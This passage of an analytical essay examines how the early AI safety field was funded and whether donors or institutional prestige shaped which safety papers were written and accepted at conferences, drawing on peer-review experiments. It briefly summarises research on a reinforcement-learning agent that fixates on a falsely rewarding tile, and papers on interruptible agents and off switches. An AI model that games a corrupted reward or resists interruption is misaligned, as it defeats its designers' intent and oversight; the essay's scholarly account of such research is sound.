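Hoffman, an early critic who had by then left GiveWell, described the OpenAI grant as the purchase of a board seat. In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, he argued that OpenAI was probably not working on problems relevant to superintelligence and would draw attention and resources away from MIRI and FHI, which were working on them. He suspected that such organisations would eventually find it harder to raise money. That didn't happen at first. MIRI received its $3.75 million half a year after the OpenAI grant,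 and FHI received £13.3 million in 2018.

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues at Princeton trace the field to ideas from effective altruism and the study of existential risk. They argue that its members sustain it by recruiting people and producing knowledge in ways that reinforce each other, and examine four such practices: online forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. According to a Princeton CITP abstract for a talk by Ahmed, members have also spread through companies, universities and policy organisations, which keeps their views in the wider debate.

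The early careers fit this account fairly well. Leike came to the subject through reading online, and 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that came out of effective altruism, published interviews with Amodei in 2017 and Leike in March 2018. The same few people also appear as authors, advisers, grantees and readers of each other's drafts. Most new scientific fields begin with a small group who know each other, so this pattern alone doesn't show that their conclusions were wrong. But their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of strangers.

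Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes a related complaint that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world and lost some of academia's strengths along with its problems. Leike partly shared this view. In 2019 he criticised the community for "vague blog posts" that are hard to criticise or build on, and urged it to read more of the machine learning literature and write papers for NeurIPS. The complaint therefore fits the five conference papers poorly, since their authors had done what he recommended.

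Evidence that donors chose the subjects is harder to find. In 2015 Open Philanthropy named the research directions it found particularly promising, though with low confidence. They included making AI systems' reasoning transparent, keeping systems reliable in unfamiliar situations, getting them to judge their own uncertainty correctly, and forecasting AI's effects. *Inverse Reward Design*, in which a robot meets lava for the first time, fits the direction on unfamiliar situations. The other four papers are about interruptions, off switches and learning what people want. Open Philanthropy thought early work on learning human values might also be useful, but Russell, Christiano and Evans had all taken up that subject before their grants began.

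Ideas also spread between the institutions without a safety donor's support. Everitt, Hutter and their co-authors name only the Australian Research Council as a funder in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. They study what an agent should do if some of the rewards it sees are false, and they test an idea that Taylor had presented at an AAAI workshop in 2016. The agent picks at random among all the places where the reward was above some threshold, instead of going where it has seen the highest reward. The test grid had 25 tiles, including one that displayed a reward of 1 but was worth nothing. With four good tiles, each worth 0.9, an ordinary Q-learning agent spent nearly all its time on the false tile and averaged 0.009 in true reward. The best version of Taylor's agent averaged 0.77, or 0.38 when there was only one good tile.

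The paper also criticises the Berkeley group's approach, because a robot that learns from a person's actions can still settle on the wrong goal if it misreads those actions in certain situations. Krakovna, one of the authors, had co-founded FLI, and the paper's problem and method came from the circle. But a public grant paid for the work, and the Berkeley group had received more money from FLI and Open Philanthropy than any other university group.

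Later data also suggest that grants and research topics are only loosely related. *A genealogy of AI safety* reports that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, received about 37 times as much attention from researchers as its roughly $1 million in grants would predict. That figure overstates the mismatch, because AI companies pay many interpretability researchers, and their salaries aren't counted as grants.

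Defenders of the donors reply that few others would have paid, which is largely true for institutions. Open Philanthropy knew of nobody else likely to give CHAI substantial support soon, and MIRI had no university to support it. The claim is less true for individual papers. Public agencies supported four of the seven, though some of that money was for other purposes. The European Research Council, for instance, had funded a project on unreliable computer networks. A professor with such a grant can write a safety paper on the side but can't easily found a safety institute.

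Open Philanthropy was also uneasy about the concentration. It usually hesitates to provide too large a share of an organisation's income. It wrote on its OpenAI page that it was comfortable with its share of OpenAI's funding, but that this was "less true of other grantees in this space". *A genealogy of AI safety* says the field had been a "one-donor field" and that government money overtook philanthropy only around 2023. That label is too strong for 2015 and 2016, when Musk and the Leverhulme Trust were also giving millions, but it fits CHAI's later private funding quite well.

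Open Philanthropy published the ties for two of the grants, so the defence that they were public holds in those cases. That defence is much weaker for the years after August 2017. Disclosure also doesn't remove a conflict of interest, and it helps only if someone independent can act on it.

Outside experts reviewed the 2015 proposals, and eight reviewed MIRI's papers in 2016. For the $30 million grant to OpenAI, the grant page describes visits, conversations with OpenAI's leaders and other organisations, and advice from the technical advisers, but no outside panel. Open Philanthropy was funding a partnership rather than a set of research results, so referees would have had less to assess. But the grant was 60 times the size of MIRI's 2016 award, and it involved the closest personal ties Open Philanthropy had disclosed in these cases.

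## Did affiliation help papers get accepted?

A famous institution can help a paper get accepted in two ways. Referees may favour the paper because they know where it comes from. Or the institution may help its researchers do better work, by giving them experienced colleagues, paid time and computing power, so that referees would accept the paper whoever had written it. Both put outsiders at a disadvantage, but only in the first case do referees treat the same work differently.

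### What the referees could find out

All four conferences used double-blind review, so authors had to submit their papers without their names. UAI told them not to disclose their identities or affiliations (*Submission Instructions*, 2016), and NIPS also ruled out acknowledgements (*Author / Submission / Reviewer Instructions*, 2016). A referee who read only the submission couldn't tell who had paid for the work, so a funder's name can hardly have influenced the reviews.

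Preprints were the weak point in anonymous review because they could reveal who wrote a paper. In 2016 and 2017, NIPS allowed them and asked referees not to look for them actively, but a referee who already knew of one could still review the paper. In *Frequently Asked Questions*, IJCAI's programme chair, Sierra (2017), explained that the anonymity requirement covered "only the submitted paper" and that the committee would be told not to identify authors with search engines. UAI's call for papers barred work that another refereed venue was considering or had accepted, but didn't mention preprints.

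The dates show which authors a curious referee could have identified:

| Paper | Submission deadline | Decision | First public version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safely Interruptible Agents | 1 March 2016 | 6 May 2016 | 1 June 2016 |
| Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning | 20 May 2016 | After 22 July 2016 | 9 June 2016 |
| The Off-Switch Game | 20 February 2017 | 23 April 2017 | November 2016 |
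| Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences | 19 May 2017 | Summer 2017 | 12 June 2017 |
| Inverse Reward Design | 19 May 2017 | Summer 2017 | November 2017 |
| Swiss paper on several agents | 19 May 2017 | Summer 2017 | April 2017 |

The referees of "Safely Interruptible Agents" had little chance of looking up its authors. According to UAI's *The Logistics of the Reviewing Process* (2016), three referees and a more senior meta-reviewer handled each paper. They wrote their reviews between 14 March and 7 April and finished discussing them by 27 April, about five weeks before MIRI announced the paper. They could still have guessed who wrote it, because the paper combined Armstrong's problem with Orseau's kind of mathematics and few people worked on either. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) cite a survey of three other double-blind computer science conferences, where referees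 guessed an author in only 14 to 30 percent of reviews. When they guessed, they got at least one author right 72 to 85 percent of the time.

The Berkeley group posted its first paper 20 days after the NIPS deadline, while referees were still reviewing submissions. Referees could identify the 2017 paper from OpenAI and DeepMind much more easily, since both laboratories publicised it on their websites less than four weeks after the deadline. *The Off-Switch Game* had been online for about three months when IJCAI closed submissions. *Inverse Reward Design* wasn't public until after NIPS had made its decisions.

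In 2016 the NIPS area chairs, who made the decisions, could see authors' names without finding a preprint. Double-blind review therefore protected the Berkeley paper from its referees' prejudices but not from those of the area chair who weighed their reports.

At the 2017 conference, the programme chairs presented figures on how much preprints mattered. According to NIPS's *opening remarks* (2017), authors had posted 43 percent of submissions online:

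| Submissions | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|
| Not posted | 15% |
| Posted | 29% |
| Posted, but not seen by referees | 25% |
| Posted and seen by referees | 35% |

These rates are consistent only if referees saw about two fifths of the posted papers, or roughly one in six of all submissions. The slides also list a figure of 10 percent for "saw", but don't specify what it is a percentage of. It may be a share of individual reviews, since each paper had at least three.

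Favouritism doesn't explain most of the gap in acceptance rates between papers posted as preprints and unposted papers. Posted papers that no referee had seen had a 25 percent acceptance rate, against 15 percent for unposted ones, and a preprint can't influence someone who hasn't seen it. Authors probably post their stronger papers, or stronger groups post more often. Posted papers that referees had seen did a further 10 points better. That could come from favouritism, but referees are also more likely to have come across good papers. The chairs said on a slide that many hypotheses fitted the data.

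### When referees see the names

The most relevant experiment was at the 2017 conference on web search and data mining (WSDM), which had always shown referees the authors' names. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, randomly divided the referees into two equal groups, only one of which could see names and affiliations. Each of the 500 papers went to two referees from each group, though 47 received only three reviews.

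Tomkins and colleagues used the scores from the referees who couldn't see names as a measure of each paper's quality. They then checked whether the other referees recommended some kinds of paper more often than this measure predicted. The last column below applies their estimates to a paper that would otherwise have a 25 percent chance of a favourable review:

| Paper has an author who is… | Number of papers | Odds of a favourable review multiplied by | Chance rises from 25% to |
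|---|---|---|---|
| At Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook | 90 | 2.10 | 41% |
| Famous | 81 | 1.63 | 35% |
| At one of the top 50 universities for computer science | 135 | 1.58 | 34% |

"Famous" meant at least three earlier papers at WSDM and at least 100 papers in all. Coming from one of the four companies helped a paper as much as a 0.92 standard deviation increase in its quality. The two groups of reviewers gave about the same scores on average, so well-known authors seem to have gained at the expense of everyone else.

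Before reading any papers, referees who could see names also volunteered to review about a fifth fewer than those who couldn't, and slightly favoured papers from leading universities and companies. This complicates the result, because a referee who chose a paper for its authors may differ from one who chose it for its title. The experiment ended once the referees had entered their scores, so it doesn't show how many final decisions would have changed.

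A more serious objection is that the WSDM test can report a bias that doesn't exist. *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* (2019) shows that this can happen at least half the time, even when the test is set to give a false alarm less than 5 percent of the time. If papers from leading institutions really are better and the blind referees measure quality imprecisely, the test can attribute some of the real difference in quality to the authors' names. The blind referees at WSDM did measure quality imprecisely, since the scores of two such referees for the same paper had a correlation of only 0.38.

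Tomkins and colleagues describe an orthopaedics study that avoids this problem because every referee read the same manuscript, a fabricated paper that listed two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons as its authors. Of the 119 referees who completed a review, those who could see the names were significantly more favourable. In an older experiment on 1,498 economics papers, only authors from middle-ranking institutions did better when referees knew who they were. Authors from the top and bottom institutions did about equally well either way.

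The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the largest in machine learning, began hiding authors' names from reviewers in 2018. *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?* (2021) compares 5,027 papers from before and after the change and reports that the most prestigious authors' scores fell significantly.

Referees probably favour well-known authors when they can see the names, though the WSDM figures may be too high. The advantage would have been smaller for the safety papers, because the names weren't on the submissions and many referees presumably never looked them up.

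### How much depends on chance

NIPS measured how far its decisions depend on who happens to review a paper. In 2014 the programme chairs sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees, neither of which knew what the other had decided. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, report the results for the 166 papers that went through the whole process:

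| | First committee accepted | First committee rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Second committee accepted | 22 | 22 |
| Second committee rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed about 43 papers, roughly a quarter. The share was that low because most submissions were clear rejections, which both committees could easily agree on. Each committee turned down about half of the papers the other had accepted. Committees that picked papers at random would have turned down about three quarters, so the real ones did only somewhat better than chance.

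Cortes and Lawrence traced much of this to differences of opinion. After they corrected for some referees being stricter than others, about half of the variation in scores reflected the paper and half reflected the individual referee's view of it. Scores predicted how often rejected papers would be cited over the next seven years, but not accepted ones, which suggests that referees were better at recognising weak papers than at ranking good ones.

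NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers and got almost the same result. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the two committees disagreed on 23 percent of papers, and that one committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. On 24 papers, the committees reached opposite decisions even though each was unanimous.

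Which papers NeurIPS chose for a talk or short presentation depended even more on chance. One committee chose 29 papers and the other chose 25, but only three were on both lists. Being chosen for a talk at NIPS in 2017 is therefore weak evidence that *Inverse Reward Design* was better than the other papers.

If the safety papers were typical accepted papers, each would have had about an even chance of being accepted by another committee. Four of them, counting the Swiss one, appeared at NIPS in 2016 and 2017, so the chance of all four being accepted again would have been about 1 in 16. They may still have deserved acceptance, because many rejected papers would also have been accepted on a second try.

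### Preprints and prestige

ICLR is the best place to study the effect of preprints because it publishes reviews of rejected papers as well as accepted ones. Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) matched each of 1,486 papers from 2018 to 2022 that had been posted before the end of reviewing with a similar paper that hadn't, and used later citations to adjust for differences in quality. In seven of their nine versions of the analysis, posting early changed the chance of acceptance by less than 4 percentage points. They found no sign that posting early helped authors from leading institutions more than others.

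This seems to conflict with *Bias at the Borderline* (Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki, 2026), which looked only at the 10,416 submissions from 2019 to 2025 whose scores were close to the acceptance threshold. An area chair had to make a judgement about each. When the referees' scores were equal, papers without an author from a top-25 institution were slightly less likely to be accepted. The gap was 3.4 percentage points when a preprint had made the authors identifiable and 0.2 points when it hadn't. The referees' own scores showed no clear gap.

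Both results can be right. Borderline papers made up about 38 percent of those Ibrahim and colleagues could analyse, so a 3.4-point gap among them comes to about 1.3 points across all papers. Elazar and colleagues could easily have missed an effect that small with about 1,500 pairs.

Ibrahim and colleagues did not call the gap discrimination. An area chair reads the paper and the discussion as well as the scores, and may notice real strengths that the scores miss. If chairs were demanding more from authors at less famous institutions, those authors' accepted papers should have turned out better than the rest. They received fewer citations, but famous authors attract citations partly because they are famous, so this doesn't rule out bias. The overall gap was too small to pass the strictest statistical test in the 2019–2025 data, but it did pass in 2026, when it was 2.8 points.

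### What an institution adds before submission

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Open Review?*, provide the best available comparison of favouritism and paper quality as explanations for higher ratings. They ranked institutions in ten tiers and compared the ratings, from 0 to 10, of more than 18,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. Among papers with no public preprint before the decisions, ratings were 0.050 points higher for each step up in the average tier of the authors' institutions. Among papers with a public preprint before reviewing began, they were 0.071 points higher per tier.

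Over the nine steps from the bottom tier to the top, this comes to 0.45 points without a preprint and 0.64 points with one. Without a preprint, referees generally couldn't know where a paper came from, so most of the 0.45 points probably reflects the quality of the papers. The extra 0.19 points with a preprint may reflect the names. By this estimate, better papers account for more than two thirds of the advantage of a prestigious institution.

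The estimate is rough because authors decide whether to post a preprint, and those who do may differ in other ways. The difference between the two groups also wasn't statistically significant when Zhao and colleagues counted only the first author's institution. But they found that affiliation mattered most near the borderline, as Ibrahim and colleagues had. They also had five AI models review 600 submissions with different descriptions of the author, and four of the models gave ratings 0.2 to 0.6 points higher when the author was described as famous. This shows that a name alone can influence a reviewer, at least when the reviewer is an AI model.

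Large companies did well at NIPS in 2017, but it is hard to say how much better than others. camel (2017), in *NIPS 2017今天开启议程*, an article on the Chinese technology site Leiphone, credits Google with 45 accepted papers, against 32 for Carnegie Mellon, 20 each for Stanford and MIT, and 16 for Berkeley. Paper Copilot's *NIPS 2017 Venue Overview* counts authors instead:

| Institution | Authors of accepted papers |
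|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon | 113 |
| DeepMind | 95 |
| MIT | 92 |
| Google | 85 |
| Microsoft | 80 |
| Berkeley | 74 |

DeepMind, Google and Microsoft together had 260 authors on accepted papers. At about 3.4 authors per paper, the 679 accepted papers would have had around 2,300 authors, so the three companies supplied about 11 percent. In a random sample of submissions, all of industry made up 12 percent of authors. Since IBM, Facebook and many smaller companies also had papers at the conference, industry was probably more successful than average. However, the two counts come from different sources, and NIPS didn't publish acceptance rates for individual companies. Google may have had so many papers mainly because it submitted so many.

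The practical benefits that Jan Leike and Open Philanthropy's advisers described came mainly from people, such as DeepMind's research engineers or a graduate student's supervisor. Computing power mattered less for the safety papers than it would for similar papers now, since even the OpenAI and DeepMind paper needed only a modest amount.

### Why the reviews can't settle it

A paper with mixed reviews may get in because the area chair trusts its authors or because it happened to be assigned a sympathetic chair, and the published record looks the same either way. NIPS had planned to publish meta-reviews, the area chairs' summaries, but the public files on the safety papers contain only the referees' reports, without scores. According to von Luxburg and colleagues, NIPS set up an exhibition of rejected papers in 2016, but only for authors who chose to take part, so it is a poor sample of rejected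 safety papers.

Even with complete files on these papers, we couldn't tell whether affiliation helped, because there are too few papers. Suppose a borderline paper has a 50 percent chance of acceptance and a famous institution raises it to 53.4 percent, the gap that Ibrahim and colleagues found for papers with preprints. A paper from a famous institution would then be only 7 percent more likely to be accepted, so a single acceptance is almost no evidence of whether affiliation helped. A researcher would need roughly 3,400 borderline papers from famous institutions, and as many from others, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that small.

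The effect might have been much larger. If the WSDM estimate for leading companies applied to final decisions, a paper's chance of acceptance would rise from 50 to 68 percent. A researcher would still need about 120 papers in each group to detect the difference.

### The individual papers

Favouritism is least likely for "Safely Interruptible Agents", because its referees had no public version to look up to see who wrote it. DeepMind and Oxford more plausibly helped by paying two specialists to work on the problem. But without the reviews, we can't tell whether the paper was accepted easily or narrowly.

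Of all the papers, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the most reason to suspect that reputation helped. Its reviews were lukewarm, one referee doubted the proofs, and the area chair could see that Stuart Russell and Pieter Abbeel were among the authors. A chair unsure about a proof might reasonably have trusted them to fix it. The referees show no sign of having been swayed by the names, even though the preprint was public while they worked. Chance explains the acceptance just as well as reputation does.

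The referees of the preferences paper are more likely to have known who wrote it, yet two of the three were unenthusiastic. If those two recognised the paper, the laboratories' reputation wasn't enough to persuade them. The favourable referee may have noticed the attention the paper was already getting, and an area chair might have cared about the laboratories' reputation. But the paper's main achievement depended on the laboratories' staff and experience, so their help with the research explains its acceptance better than favouritism does. The mixed reviews suggest it needed some luck too.

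*Inverse Reward Design* is the clearest example of a Berkeley paper that did well when referees couldn't see its authors' names. There was no preprint to reveal them, and the reviews were more favorable than those of the group's first paper. A knowledgeable referee could have guessed the authors from the subject and citations, but a guess influences a referee less than a printed name does. By then the group also had a year's experience of what referees objected to.

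*The Off-Switch Game* appeared as a preprint early enough to give IJCAI's referees plenty of time to learn who had written it. In an anonymous survey by Rastogi and colleagues, more than a third of referees at two other conferences in 2021 admitted searching online for a paper they were reviewing. IJCAI's referees may have done the same despite their instructions, but without their reports there is no evidence of whether it affected their decision.

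Preprints of the Swiss paper and the preferences paper were both public before the NIPS deadline, so referees could have identified either paper's authors just as easily. Those who looked up the Swiss paper would have found EPFL's name, but no famous AI laboratory or well-known safety researcher. It still received more favourable reviews than the preferences paper, but one pair of papers can't rule out favouritism.
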